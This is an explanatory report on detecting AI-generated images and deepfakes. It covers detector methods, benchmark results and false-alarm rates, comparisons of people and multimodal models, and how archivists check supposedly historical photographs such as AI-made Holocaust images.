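Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, found that retraining the whole network worked better than freezing it. The two results may be compatible, because the tests differed. Castaneda and colleagues trained and tested on different parts of the same collection, so learning that collection's particular fakes helps. Ojha and colleagues tested mostly on pictures from generators that weren't represented in the training data.

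Castaneda and colleagues also made heat maps of the areas that most affected each decision. Networks that gave the same answer often relied on different parts of the picture. One frequently relied on the nose and mouth, another on the eyes. A heat map can show which areas affected a detector's decision, but not whether those areas contained real traces of forgery.

Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *CO-SPY*, compared detectors that rely on pixel traces with detectors that rely on broader features, including Ojha and colleagues' method. After training on an early version of Stable Diffusion, the two groups had opposite weaknesses:

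| Type of detector | Newest generators | Effect of light JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel traces | Generally worked well | Accuracy fell by about 17% |
| Broader features | About 50% accuracy | Accuracy fell by about 2% |

Nearly all generators enlarge their pictures internally, which may explain why pixel traces carry over from one generator to another. The broader features survive compression, but they depend more than pixel traces do on the styles and subjects in the training pictures. Cheng and colleagues improved both types and combined them in one detector, which adjusts the weight of each type for every picture.

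### Reconstruction error

A diffusion model can also help to identify its own pictures. A method called DIRE adds noise to the picture, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and compares the result with the original. Mahara and Rishe (2025), in *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images*, give the formula:

DIRE(x) = ‖x − x′‖₁

Here x is the picture and x′ is its reconstruction. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. Suppose three neighbouring pixels in a generated face have the values 100, 150 and 200, and the reconstruction gives 101, 149 and 200. The differences add up to 2. If the same values came from a photograph, the reconstruction might give 104, 145 and 203, for a total of 12.

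Diffusion models reproduce generated pictures more accurately than photographs, which contain details, such as the grain of a particular sensor, that the models capture poorly. A small reconstruction error therefore suggests that a diffusion model made the picture. But a blank wall is easy to reconstruct in either kind of picture, so DIRE passes the differences between the picture and its reconstruction to a trained classifier instead of applying a cut-off to the total error.

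Editing, compression or a very different generator can weaken the signal. Mahara and Rishe report that DIRE works well on blurred and compressed pictures, but Cheng and colleagues got 28% higher accuracy on compressed pictures with a simpler reconstruction. Their method passes the picture through an autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, without adding noise, and examines what changed. Many generators finish with a similar decoder, which leaves coarser traces than simple enlargement does, so the traces survive JPEG compression better.

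### Blending boundaries

A face swap places a new face in a genuine frame, so a detector can look for the border between them. As in a traditional splice, the noise and compression patterns change at this border, even if the colours match. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) describes a network that draws the border.

The forger's software combines the pictures with a mask, M, which is 1 inside the new face, 0 outside it, and in between along the softened edge. The detector learns to estimate this value for each pixel:

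border = 4 × M × (1 − M)

From the inside of the edge to the outside, M might be 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The border values are then 0, 0.36, 1, 0.36 and 0, which form a bright line around the face. For an untouched photograph, the correct output is black everywhere.

The researchers could train this network without deepfakes. They took a genuine face, chose another at random from the 100 with the most similar layout of features, and blended the two. The network therefore had to learn the signs of blending in general rather than the faults of one face-swapping program.

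Shiohara and Yamasaki found a simpler way to make training images, by blending a photograph with itself. Their program makes two copies of a picture, changes the colour or sharpness of one, and slightly resizes and shifts the copy that will supply the face. It then blends that face into the other copy. These "self-blended images" can have four faults that are also common in face swaps: misplaced features, a visible border, mismatched colour and mismatched fine detail. Because both faces belong to the same person, the faults are subtle, so the network trains on harder examples than clumsy swaps would provide.

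A detector trained only on genuine pictures and their self-blended versions reached an AUC of 0.93 on Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity face swaps, but only 0.72 on clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Many of those clips have heavy compression, reduced resolution or added noise, which can hide the border around a blended face. A face generated together with its background has no such border.

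### Movement, pulse and speech

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset in which some videos were made by pasting the best-matching photograph of a face into each frame. The jumps between photographs are obvious when the video plays, but a detector that examines each frame separately could miss them.

Video detectors can instead measure how a face changes over time. A face-swapping network that makes each frame separately can easily produce small jumps in the lips or jaw. Shiohara and Yamasaki describe a detector called FTCN, in which each filter covers one pixel position across several frames, so it responds to changes over time rather than patterns within a frame. Another detector, LipForensics, starts with a network trained to read lips and looks for unnatural mouth movements.

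Detectors that analyze movement across frames don't always outperform those that look at single frames. On Celeb-DF, LipForensics had an AUC of 0.82 and FTCN 0.87, both below the 0.93 for self-blended images, a single-frame method. Dropped frames, a low frame rate or a hand in front of the mouth can make movement harder to measure. A detector can also check whether the lips match the sound, since lips normally close for "m", "b" and "p", but a good face swap may pass this test.

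Blood flow is another possible signal. Skin changes colour slightly with each heartbeat, so software can average the colour of the forehead or cheeks in every frame and look for a regular rhythm. At 72 beats per minute and 30 frames per second, the colour should complete a cycle every 25 frames. A network that generates each frame separately may not reproduce this rhythm, or may produce different rhythms on the two cheeks.

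The colour change caused by a pulse is so small that compression, head movement or a flickering lamp can hide it in genuine video, so a missing pulse is weak evidence of forgery. A visible pulse doesn't prove that the face is genuine either, because a face swap might keep some of the original person's pulse if it copies the changing colour of their skin.

### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model is a chatbot that accepts pictures as well as text. A user can upload a photograph, ask whether it is genuine, and get a written answer. CLIP also learned from pictures and text, but it only measures how well the two match and can't write an explanation.

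These models can also check whether the scene makes sense. Suppose a picture shows a Wimbledon tennis final on red clay. A detector trained on pixel traces has no information about Wimbledon, but a language model may flag the clay because the tournament is played on grass. A model with access to a search engine could also look for reports of the event.

This approach doesn't depend on fine pixel patterns, so it can still work on a low-quality copy. It can also raise doubts about a traditional edit or a false caption. But a close-up portrait of an unknown person gives the model little to check, and a careful forger can choose a plausible scene. Real events can also be surprising, and a model without search may wrongly reject a genuine picture of something that happened after its training.

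The model's explanation needs checking too. It may describe a normal hand as distorted, or include reasons that had little to do with how the model reached its answer. A stated confidence of 90% isn't a reliable probability unless someone has tested how often answers with that stated confidence are right.

### High scores on early datasets

Detectors achieved near-perfect results on FaceForensics++, Rössler and colleagues' collection of 1,000 YouTube videos and their manipulated versions. The researchers used separate videos for training and testing. The test videos showed different people from the training videos but had the same forgery programs and compression levels.

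| Who or what judged the frames | Uncompressed | Lightly compressed | Heavily compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with hand-designed noise measurements | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.4% |
| XceptionNet, a neural network | 99.4% | 97.5% | 85.5% |
| People | 72% | 71% | 61% |

The detector with hand-designed measurements outperformed people on uncompressed video but did worse than people on heavily compressed video. XceptionNet outperformed people at every compression level. The researchers had chosen videos with nearly front-facing, unobstructed faces because the forgery programs failed on others, so the test left out many awkward cases.

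They also built a harder test from 700 other videos, picking one challenging frame from each and hiding the correct answers. They resized and compressed these videos in ways they didn't disclose. XceptionNet's accuracy fell to 78.3%, even though the forgery programs were the same. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* reports that XceptionNet's AUC was above 0.99 for the type of manipulation in its training set but dropped sharply for others.

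The Deepfake Detection Challenge made it harder for a detector to succeed by learning only one set of conditions. Its 2,114 teams trained their detectors on clips without added distortions. Half of the final test came from the internet. The other half consisted of the contest's own clips, about 79% of which had blur, noise, moving text or other changes.

About 40% of the entries had a log loss above 0.69, the loss from giving every video a score of 0.5. The winner's loss was 0.20 on the contest's own clips but 0.66 on the internet videos, barely better than that baseline. The best AUC on the internet videos was 0.73. The winner could still rank fakes above genuine videos to some extent, but it often gave high probabilities to the wrong answer.

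Dolhansky and colleagues also point out that a test with equal numbers of real and fake videos hides the problem of false alarms. They suggest adjusting precision, the share of flagged videos that are really fake:

weighted precision = true alarms / (true alarms + α × false alarms)

The factor α is the ratio of genuine videos to fakes in practice, divided by the same ratio in the test. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 fakes and wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 genuine videos. In the test, about 95% of the videos it flags are fake. If α is 100, the detector wrongly flags 5,000 genuine videos for every 900 fakes it catches, so about 15% of the videos it flags are fake (900 / 5,900).

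### Learning the dataset instead of the forgery

A classifier learns any difference that reduces its errors, even one unrelated to forgery. Relying on an unrelated difference is called shortcut learning. For example, if a developer collects photographs as JPEGs from the web and saves generated pictures in PNG, a format that loses no detail, the classifier can score almost 100% by detecting JPEG's grid of 8 by 8 blocks. It will then accept a generated picture saved as a JPEG, and may reject a genuine photograph in PNG.

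Resolution can cause the same problem. If every generated picture is 1,024 pixels wide and the photographs were larger, the software that prepares the pictures for training will shrink only the photographs. The network may then learn to recognise shrinking. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by preparing the genuine pictures the same way as each generator's own training pictures.

Zhang and colleagues' spectrum detector probably learned a shortcut when it was trained on apples, relying on differences between real and fake pictures that depended on compression. It did well on other subjects after training on horses, but averaged only 57% after training on apples. The apple-trained detector was right every time on apples and oranges, but only 8% of the time on pictures in the style of the painter Cézanne. The researchers note that the original apple and orange pictures were heavily compressed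 and had little fine detail.

Detectors can also use faces and logos as shortcuts. Many early video collections showed fewer than 100 people, so a network could learn to associate particular faces with forgery. Dolhansky and colleagues used many more people and put different people in the training and test sets. They also added the logos of YouTube channels known for deepfakes to some clips, all of them genuine. If a detector had learned to treat these logos as a sign of forgery, it would wrongly flag those clips, revealing the shortcut.

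Testing a detector on a different collection can reveal a shortcut, as long as the new collection doesn't share it. Developers can also compress and resize real and fake pictures identically, or design the network to ignore irrelevant content. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) addresses shortcuts based on a picture's subject matter. Its detector, trained on fakes from ProGAN alone, averaged 97.3% on the set of generators assembled by Ojha and colleagues, whose own methods had averaged 81% to 84% on it. But those generators date from 2023 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would recognise fakes from late-2026 generators.

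## How well do detectors work on pictures in circulation?

Detectors do much worse on pictures that people have shared online than on most research collections. In a large test from October 2026, the best system caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs.

### Suspicious pictures and videos from 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had found suspicious during 2024. Much of it came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where journalists, and later the general public, could submit pictures and videos for checking. The researchers added posts from X that Community Notes volunteers had flagged as possibly manipulated. After removing pictures and videos without a realistic face, they had 1,975 images, 45 hours of video, and sound recordings.

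Seven people labelled the collection. They searched for originals, consulted fact checks and looked for signs of AI, such as lips that didn't match the sound. They left out anything they couldn't classify. The team's leader rechecked a tenth of the material and disagreed with 6.6% of the video labels and 9% of the image labels. Most disagreements were about whether a case was clear enough to label, and none of the rechecked images changed from real to fake or the reverse. Leaving out unclear cases probably made the test easier, because a fake with no visible fault and no known original is especially hard to label.

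Even so, freely available detectors did little better than guessing. Three image detectors had an average AUC of 0.97 on the collections their developers had used, but 0.54 on this collection. The average for three video detectors fell from 0.93 to 0.55. Chandra and colleagues report average falls in AUC of 45% for images and 50% for video, but their video scores give a fall of about 41%.

One of the image detectors, Ojha and colleagues' method, uses features from CLIP. It caught 99.9% of the fakes, but it must have flagged almost every picture, because only 63% of those it flagged were fake, about the same as the share of fakes in the collection.

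Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Most video detectors are built on the assumption that a fake is fake throughout and that the false part is a face. Their accuracy was 31% lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, and 17% lower when someone had altered an object, a body or the setting. Two of the detectors also did 21% worse on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models. Retraining on recent examples reduced this last gap to 5%, but videos with altered objects, bodies or settings remained difficult to detect.

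### Retrained and commercial detectors

Chandra and colleagues retrained the free detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best video detector was right 75% of the time, and the image detectors between 61% and 69%. The image scores are poor. Castaneda and colleagues point out that always answering "fake" would score 61%.

Castaneda and colleagues used the same division of the images and a method similar to Ojha and colleagues'. They raised its accuracy from 63% to 81% by retraining the whole network, with smaller adjustments at each step. At a strict threshold, their best network caught over 30% of the fakes without flagging any of the roughly 300 genuine test pictures. But they found that threshold using the test pictures themselves, so it might not work as well on new ones.

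Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial models, under contracts that prevented them from publishing which company's model got which score. The best image model was right 82% of the time and the best video model 78%. The image model missed 29% of the fakes, but 99% of the images it flagged were fake, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

They estimate that trained analysts would be right at least 90% of the time. They based this on how often the people labelling the collection agreed, and no analysts took the same test as the software. The labellers could also search for the original pictures, while the detectors had only the file.

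Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested the commercial service Hive on a newer generator, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Hive identified 84% of 200 pictures that people had posted on X within about a week of the generator's release as AI-generated, and flagged none of 200 genuine photographs. The photographs were uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014, so they may have been easier to tell from AI images than recent phone pictures would be. Hive also predicts which generator made a picture, and it usually named GPT-Image-2, so its developers had apparently trained it on that generator's output.

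Results for commercial services can vary greatly from one set of pictures to another. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh and Deshmukh, 2026) contains 100 deliberately difficult images, including face swaps, stills from generated video and AI edits of real photographs. Hive caught only 30% of the fakes, and across the five commercial services the share ranged from 25% to 99%. The service that caught the most also flagged three of the 21 genuine photographs as fake. With so few genuine photographs, one more false alarm would raise a service's false-alarm rate by almost 5 percentage points. The dataset's public page has no statement on whether its authors have a financial interest in any of the companies, so buyers have reason to look for independent results before relying on the ranking.

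### Pictures used to support public claims

The broadest recent test is *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers used AI models to search news sites, fact checks and social media for AI-generated or AI-edited pictures connected with public claims, along with some openly labelled AI advertising. Human reviewers then checked the evidence for each picture, such as an admission by its creator or a comparison with the original. The collection has 600 AI images and 638 photographs of similar subjects. Many of the pictures show people, but the collection isn't limited to faces.

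Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems. Some were classifiers that give only a score, which they call visual detectors. The rest were multimodal language models, some specially trained for detection and others general-purpose models given only a picture and a short prompt.

| Type of system | Number tested | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors | 10 | 28% | 12% | 58% |
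| Multimodal models trained for detection | 6 | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| General multimodal models | 8 | 52% | 6% | 73% |

The best system was Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general model, with a balanced accuracy of 79%. FakeVLM, one of the specially trained models, detected more of the AI images (67%) but also flagged half of the photographs as AI-generated.

Badly chosen thresholds don't fully explain the visual detectors' poor results. One detector, PE-518, averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight earlier collections but 61% on this one. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell, from 0.99 to 0.57. Yu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a combination of realistic pictures, local edits and damage from online sharing, but their test doesn't show how much each contributes.

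Different systems often missed the same pictures. Of the AI images, 222 passed as real in at least three quarters of the 24 systems, and eight passed in all 24. Flagging a picture if either of two systems flags it doesn't reliably solve this. When Yu and colleagues combined a visual detector with a general model in this way, recall typically rose by about 9 percentage points, but so did the false-alarm rate.

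The test can include only fakes that somebody has exposed, so it may leave out the most convincing ones. The photographs came from only 89 web pages, many of them from large news organisations. The false-alarm rates may therefore differ for family snapshots or profile pictures.

### Edits and their originals

For 20 of the edited pictures, Yu and colleagues also had the original photograph. A system got a pair right only if it flagged the edit and accepted the original. Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, with eight pairs right, and PE-518 got none. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most systems accepted both pictures.

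One pair shows a shopfront where parked vehicles had created a fire hazard. Someone edited two of the vehicles out of the photograph and submitted it as evidence that the hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 systems got this pair right. Most of the scene is still as the camera recorded it, so the picture as a whole gives little reason for suspicion.

Some visual detectors could partly distinguish edits from originals. Three of them gave the edit a higher fake score than the original in 14 of the 20 pairs, where guessing would average about 10, but they labeled both pictures correctly in no more than five pairs. Each pair might need a different threshold for calling a picture fake, and someone who has only the edited picture can't tell which threshold to use.

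AI enhancement can be just as hard to detect. In one case, someone used AI to sharpen a low-resolution recording, which added clear facial features and clothing details that the original didn't show. Only one of the 24 systems flagged the result. This kind of edit could lead people to identify the wrong person in a recording of a real event.

### Knowledge of places and events

General multimodal models may have done better partly because they can use knowledge about the world. For example, Kimi-K3 flagged a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Its explanation was that the sign had survived the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 and that the letters and flames looked wrong. GPT-5.6 classified the same picture as real because the light, smoke and terrain seemed consistent with a real fire. Gemini-3.8-Flash flagged a fake picture of flooding at Disney World, and its explanation mentioned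 that the layout didn't match the real park.

Yu and colleagues note that models may have encountered some of these pictures before. A model that learned about a fake from a published fact check has a large advantage that it won't have in the first hours after a new fake appears.

The text around a picture also helped the general models. For 126 of the AI images, Yu and colleagues had both the whole post and a version cropped to the picture. Cropping raised the visual detectors' average recall by 5 percentage points but lowered that of the general models by 13. In 12 posts, cropping removed both a sign that AI had made the picture, such as a watermark, and text describing the supposed event. The general models' recall on those posts fell by 45 points. When cropping removed neither, their recall barely changed. Giving a general model the whole post can therefore help when checking a picture.

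### How much a flag means

In Yu and colleagues' test, Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1.57% of genuine pictures. If it checked 10,000 pictures at those rates, and 1% of them were fake, it would catch 60 of the 100 fakes and flag about 155 of the 9,900 genuine pictures. Only about 28% of the 215 flagged pictures would be fake.

As Dolhansky and colleagues warned, the result depends heavily on how common fakes are:

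| Share of pictures that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine pictures flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 155 | 28% |
| 10% | 600 | 141 | 81% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 78 | 97% |

The same system could therefore be useful to a fact-checking group whose readers send in suspicious pictures, but unfair to users if a social network automatically deleted everything it flagged. In the 1% case, a flag still raises the chance that a picture is fake from 1% to 28%, which may justify a closer look. If the system doesn't flag a picture, the chance falls only to about 0.4%.

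These figures are also uncertain because the false-alarm rate of 1.57% comes from only ten errors in 638 photographs. The true rate could plausibly be between about 0.75% and 2.9%, so 17% to 45% of the flags would be correct in the 1% case.

One way to reduce false alarms is to require several detectors to agree. Ali tried this with Hive, three free detectors and OpenAI's check for SynthID, the invisible watermark:

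| Rule | Fakes caught, out of 200 | Photographs wrongly flagged, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five flags the picture | 196 | 56 |
| At least two agree | 183 | 4 |
| At least three agree | 138 | 0 |

Requiring two detectors to agree removed almost all the false alarms while losing few of the fakes. But if 1% of 10,000 pictures were fake, a 2% false alarm rate would still flag 198 of the 9,900 genuine ones, and only about 32% of the flagged pictures would be fake.

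Requiring three detectors to agree produced no false alarms, but 200 photographs are too few to show that the rate is zero. Ali calculates that it could be as high as 1.8%, and at that rate only 28% of the flags would be right. Anyone who wants to use a detector on millions of pictures therefore needs to test it on many thousands of genuine ones. Ali didn't compare these rules with simply using a stricter threshold for the best detector.

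People who deliberately try to evade detection may be able to reduce recall further.

### People and software on the same pictures

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, compared people and software on the kind of photographs that customers and insurers use as evidence. They collected 200 real photographs of things like damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had six image generators each make a version of every photograph. The pictures mostly show objects and documents, so the results may not apply to faces.

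The 136 participants had no forensic training. Each judged ten real and ten generated pictures without being able to zoom in, and could answer "unsure". Leaving out the 5% of answers that were "unsure", they were right 65% of the time. Four general multimodal models judged all 1,400 pictures:

| Pictures | Judged correctly by people | Judged correctly by the models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 64.2% | 100% |
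| Generated by Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Generated by Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Generated by Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| Generated by GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Generated by Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Generated by Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

The models never flagged a real photograph but caught only 44% of the generated pictures, compared with 65% for people. Balanced accuracy, which gives real and generated pictures equal weight, was 72% for the models and 65% for people. The models' average accuracy was lower than people's, at 52%, because six sevenths of the pictures they judged were generated.

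People could tell Gemini-3-Pro-Image's pictures from real photographs to some extent, since they labelled about half of its pictures as generated but only 36% of the real photographs. Tan and colleagues describe people's results for this generator as no better than chance, based on the first figure alone. People's balanced accuracy was about 56%, compared with 53% for the models, and neither is high enough to settle a dispute.

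Three detectors built for the task did even worse on the generated pictures, though they accepted at least 97.5% of the real ones. The best caught 9% of the fakes. The detector by Wang and colleagues, first published in 2019, caught 1%. Ojha and colleagues' method caught none, although it flagged nearly everything as fake in Chandra and colleagues' test. The same detector can therefore label nearly every picture fake in one set and nearly every picture real in another.

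The models were overconfident. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when its confidence rating was 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when the rating was 7. People's accuracy rose with their confidence, to 82% at the highest rating. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because most of the pictures they judged were generated, which made their many confident answers of "real" more likely to be wrong.

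People and models also tended to make different mistakes. People mistook 51% of the real receipts for generated ones, often because of creases or uneven printing, whereas the best model correctly classified 90% of all the receipts, real and generated. But all four models accepted as real a generated picture of burnt toast served beside freshly diced tomatoes. One participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way.

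Across the whole set, people's accuracy on each picture correlated only weakly with each model's (0.26 to 0.34). Correlations between models were much stronger (0.66 to 0.84), and all four missed the same 39% of the generated pictures. A person may therefore add more to one model's judgement than a second model would.

Tan and colleagues didn't test people and models working together. People and models both gave the wrong answer for about 15% of the pictures, so combining their answers couldn't have helped there. For the other pictures, somebody would have to decide which answer to trust when they disagreed. In Groh and colleagues' experiment with video, people who saw a program's wrong prediction often changed a correct answer.

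A reviewer could treat a model's flag as a reason to investigate and give little weight to its judgment that a picture is real. A flag isn't proof, though. The models in this test raised no false alarms on 200 photographs, but the general models in Yu and colleagues' test wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 17% of news photographs and similar pictures.

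## How can a picture presented as archival be checked?

The best evidence about an old photograph usually comes from outside the picture: which archive holds the original, who took it, when somebody first published it, and whether it agrees with other photographs of the same place and time. New pictures can also carry a signed record or an invisible watermark, but many have neither.

### Invented pictures of the Holocaust

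The Auschwitz Memorial regularly posts archival photographs of victims with short biographies. The people behind a Facebook page called "90's History" reworded these posts and added AI-generated pictures, according to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*. They replaced a grainy photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman whom the Nazis deported to Auschwitz in 1942, with a polished portrait. They also invented a birthday scene with a cake for Léon Gorfinkel, a French Jewish child murdered at Auschwitz.

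The victims were real, and the biographical details came from the Memorial. A reader who looked up a name would find that the person had existed, and might wrongly conclude that the face was real too. Another page, "Timeless Tales", posted fake names as well. The Memorial reported both pages to Facebook's owner, Meta, which replied that the content didn't violate its policies.

The historian Iris Groschek told the news agency AFP that such pictures spread widely during 2025, with some sites carrying a new one every minute (CBS News, *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop" rewriting history*, 2026). In January 2026, more than 30 German memorials, archives and other institutions published an open letter to social media platforms. According to the letter, which the Arolsen Archives have posted in full, some "content farms" make these pictures to earn advertising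 money from the emotional impact of the Holocaust, while other people make them to dilute the facts or swap the roles of victims and perpetrators. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation for the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, told AFP that some pictures show well-fed prisoners, which suggests that conditions in the camps weren't so bad.

The signatories asked platforms to work with archives on detection, act without waiting for complaints, and let users report distorted history as misinformation. They also wanted them to stop paying the accounts responsible, label all AI-generated content, and remove any that breaks the labelling rule. By 27 January, according to Groschek, TikTok had said it wanted to stop the accounts from earning money, but none of the American companies had replied.

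### "Generic pastness"

The media scholar Roland Meyer argues that image generators replace the details of a particular historical moment with a generic "pastness", a term he takes from the theorist Fredric Jameson (Bibliotheca Hertziana seminar announcement, *Generic Pastness. AI Image Synthesis and the Virtualization of the Archive*, 2023).

A generator learns which visual features tend to go with which words. If many training pictures of concentration camps are black and white and show barbed wire, a prompt for a camp will tend to produce both. The training pictures also include paintings, film scenes and images from video games, as DW's *Fact check* (2026) explains, so a generated picture of the past may draw on films as much as on archival photographs. Meyer told DW that such pictures are "a mirror of our present", because they look convincing when they match what viewers already expect.

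*AI produces stereotypical and anachronistic images when portraying the past*, a study from Malmö University in Sweden, offers some support. The researchers report that when they asked for cyclists in Scandinavia, the model nearly always put Norwegian mountains behind them. When they asked for a meeting of three famous writers that probably never happened, the model produced generic pictures with blurred faces instead of declining.

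Clichés in a picture are a reason to suspect AI, but they don't prove it, since human photographers also repeat familiar compositions. The absence of clichés proves little either, because a user can upload genuine photographs as references and ask for the same camera position, awkward framing and poses. So a scholar's claim in The Jerusalem Post that AI can't generate the "perpetrator perspective" of many Nazi photographs seems too strong.

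### Easy to imitate and hard to test

Viewers expect old photographs to have grain, blur, scratches and no colour. These features can hide the mistakes generators make in details such as fingers, badges and background faces. A user can request the features in the prompt or add them afterwards with ordinary editing software. Genuine old photographs also often circulate online as small, heavily compressed copies, so poor quality isn't suspicious in itself.

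The tests for camera traces are of little use here, because a scan has only the scanner's sensor noise. A forger can exploit this by printing a generated portrait and scanning the print. The file then has scanner noise, as a scan of a real archival print would, and printing and scanning may have damaged the fine pixel patterns that many detectors rely on. The recent detector tests didn't focus on scans of historical prints, so their error rates may not apply to such scans.

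Examining the print could still expose a forgery. Under a magnifying glass, an inkjet print shows dots of ink instead of photographic grain. Modern paper also often contains brighteners that glow under ultraviolet light. Manufacturers didn't add these to photographic paper until about the 1950s. Both checks require the physical print, so they can't be done on a picture posted online.

Most viewers also have no memory of the original to compare with the fake. Many people would notice a wrong face on Winston Churchill, but very few have seen the real photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong. Even famous images can mislead when a generator extends them. DW describes an AI video based on Joe Rosenthal's photograph of US troops raising a flag on Iwo Jima in 1945, in which the camera moves in to show the soldiers' faces. A viewer might take it for period film, but anyone can compare it with the genuine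 film of the flag-raising, shot by the Marine cameraman Bill Genaust.

### A speech Nixon never gave

The short film *In Event of Moon Disaster* (2019) combines genuine archival footage with a deepfake. In 1969 William Safire, a speechwriter for US President Richard Nixon, prepared a speech in case the Apollo 11 astronauts were stranded on the moon. Nixon never needed it, but in the film he appears to read it on television.

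The makers used deep learning to create a synthetic voice and change the movements of Nixon's mouth and lips, according to MIT Center for Advanced Virtuality's *About the Project*. The film's directors, Panetta and Burgund, write in *Stranding astronauts on the moon* that they spent weeks adding background sound, adjusting the audio frequencies and changing the length of each phrase to match the lip movements. The result has the fuzzy picture and high-pitched hiss of a recording from the period, as Boston.com noted in *Using deepfake technology, MIT crafts the Nixon 'moon disaster' speech* (2020).

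They needed no AI to make the lunar lander seem to crash. They did this by re-editing real NASA footage.

| Part of the film | Where it came from | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the speech | A document from 1969 | Nixon never delivered them |
| Nixon's body and surroundings | Genuine footage | He was giving a different speech |
| Nixon's voice and mouth | Deep learning | Both |
| Spacecraft | Genuine NASA footage | The order of the shots suggests a crash |

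The story would still be false even if an archivist confirmed that the document and the NASA footage were genuine. Checking a film made from archival material therefore means finding the full original of each clip and seeing what the editor removed or rearranged.

Panetta and Burgund asked visitors to their website which parts of the film were real. People seemed sure only that the NASA footage was genuine, and divided about evenly on the other three questions. Slightly more than half recognised that Nixon's face was synthetic. The directors don't say how many people answered, and they had made clear that the film was fake, so the quiz doesn't measure how many people would believe the disaster happened. But it suggests that people can know a film is fake and still be unsure which parts are fake.

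### What an archivist checks

Archivists rely on provenance, and especially on the chain of custody, the documented sequence of people and institutions that have held an item. Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from a group led by the Library of Congress, note that archivists have worked on this principle since at least the nineteenth century. For a photograph, the main checks are these:

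| What to establish | How to check it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Holding institution | Find the picture in the institution's own catalogue | Anyone can type an archive's name under a picture |
| Inventory number | Look it up and compare the pictures | A forger can borrow another picture's number |
| Negative or print | Ask which the archive holds, and look for stamps on the back or neighbouring frames on the film | Retouchers made new negatives from altered prints |
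| Photographer | Find out whether the person was there and took similar pictures | Old credits can be wrong or missing |
| Earliest publication | Search dated newspapers, books and websites | The first caption may already have been false |
| Dated pictures of the same subject | Compare buildings, clothes and faces | Few may survive |

If a newspaper printed the picture in 1946, it can't be AI-generated, because image generators didn't exist then, although a retoucher may have altered it. A picture that first appeared on Facebook in 2025 is harder to judge, because families still find old photographs that were never published. If it is one of these, the person who posted it should be able to say who has the print and let someone examine it.

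Neighbouring frames are also strong evidence. Photographers often took several pictures of a scene, and a strip of film that shows the same people a moment before and after is much harder to fake than a single image.

A picture can pass all these checks and still have the wrong caption. Historians long knew one photograph of a Nazi execution as "The Last Jew in Vinnitsa". According to The Jerusalem Post, the historian Jürgen Matthäus established in 2025 that it was taken on 28 July 1941 at the citadel of Berdychiv, another town in what is now Ukraine. One of his tools was AI, which he used to analyse patterns in the evidence. Murray and Sternfeld make the general point that an archive can vouch for an item's authenticity, but researchers have to determine whether its content is true.

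### The nurse at Ravensbrück

The Jerusalem Post article also examines a picture from a Facebook account called "Threads of Time". It shows a nurse carrying a smiling young woman between barbed-wire fences, with other women walking behind them. According to the caption, the nurse was Elzbieta Kowalska, a Polish woman whom guards were forcing on a death march from Ravensbrück, the women's concentration camp north of Berlin, as Soviet troops approached.

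The writer, an associate professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, first searched for Kowalska and found little beyond Facebook posts that repeated the story. One post showed a nurse with Kowalska's name on her uniform but a completely different face.

The next step was to compare the setting with genuine photographs of Ravensbrück. Very few exist, but 92 survive in an SS album from 1940 and 1941, and a few others were taken just after the liberation. None shows a place resembling the one in the Facebook picture.

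The supposed photographer was another problem. Anyone taking pictures on a death march would presumably have been a guard or had the guards' permission, and would have had no obvious reason to portray a prisoner as a hero. The women also look confidently into the camera.

The picture resembled well-known images of Auschwitz, including a film of Soviet nurses leading children between barbed-wire fences. It was also extremely sharp and symmetrical, and the account often posted pictures from the Holocaust. The writer concluded that the picture was "highly likely" to be AI-generated.

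This caution is justified because the evidence against the caption is stronger than the evidence that the picture is AI-generated. The album is about four years older than the supposed march, so the camp could have changed, but the mismatch adds to the other problems with the story. A still from a feature film would raise the same problems if it carried this caption. Only the look of the picture and the account's habits suggest AI in particular. If the account's owner could name an archive that holds the negative, the conclusion would have to change.

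### Comparing faces with dated photographs

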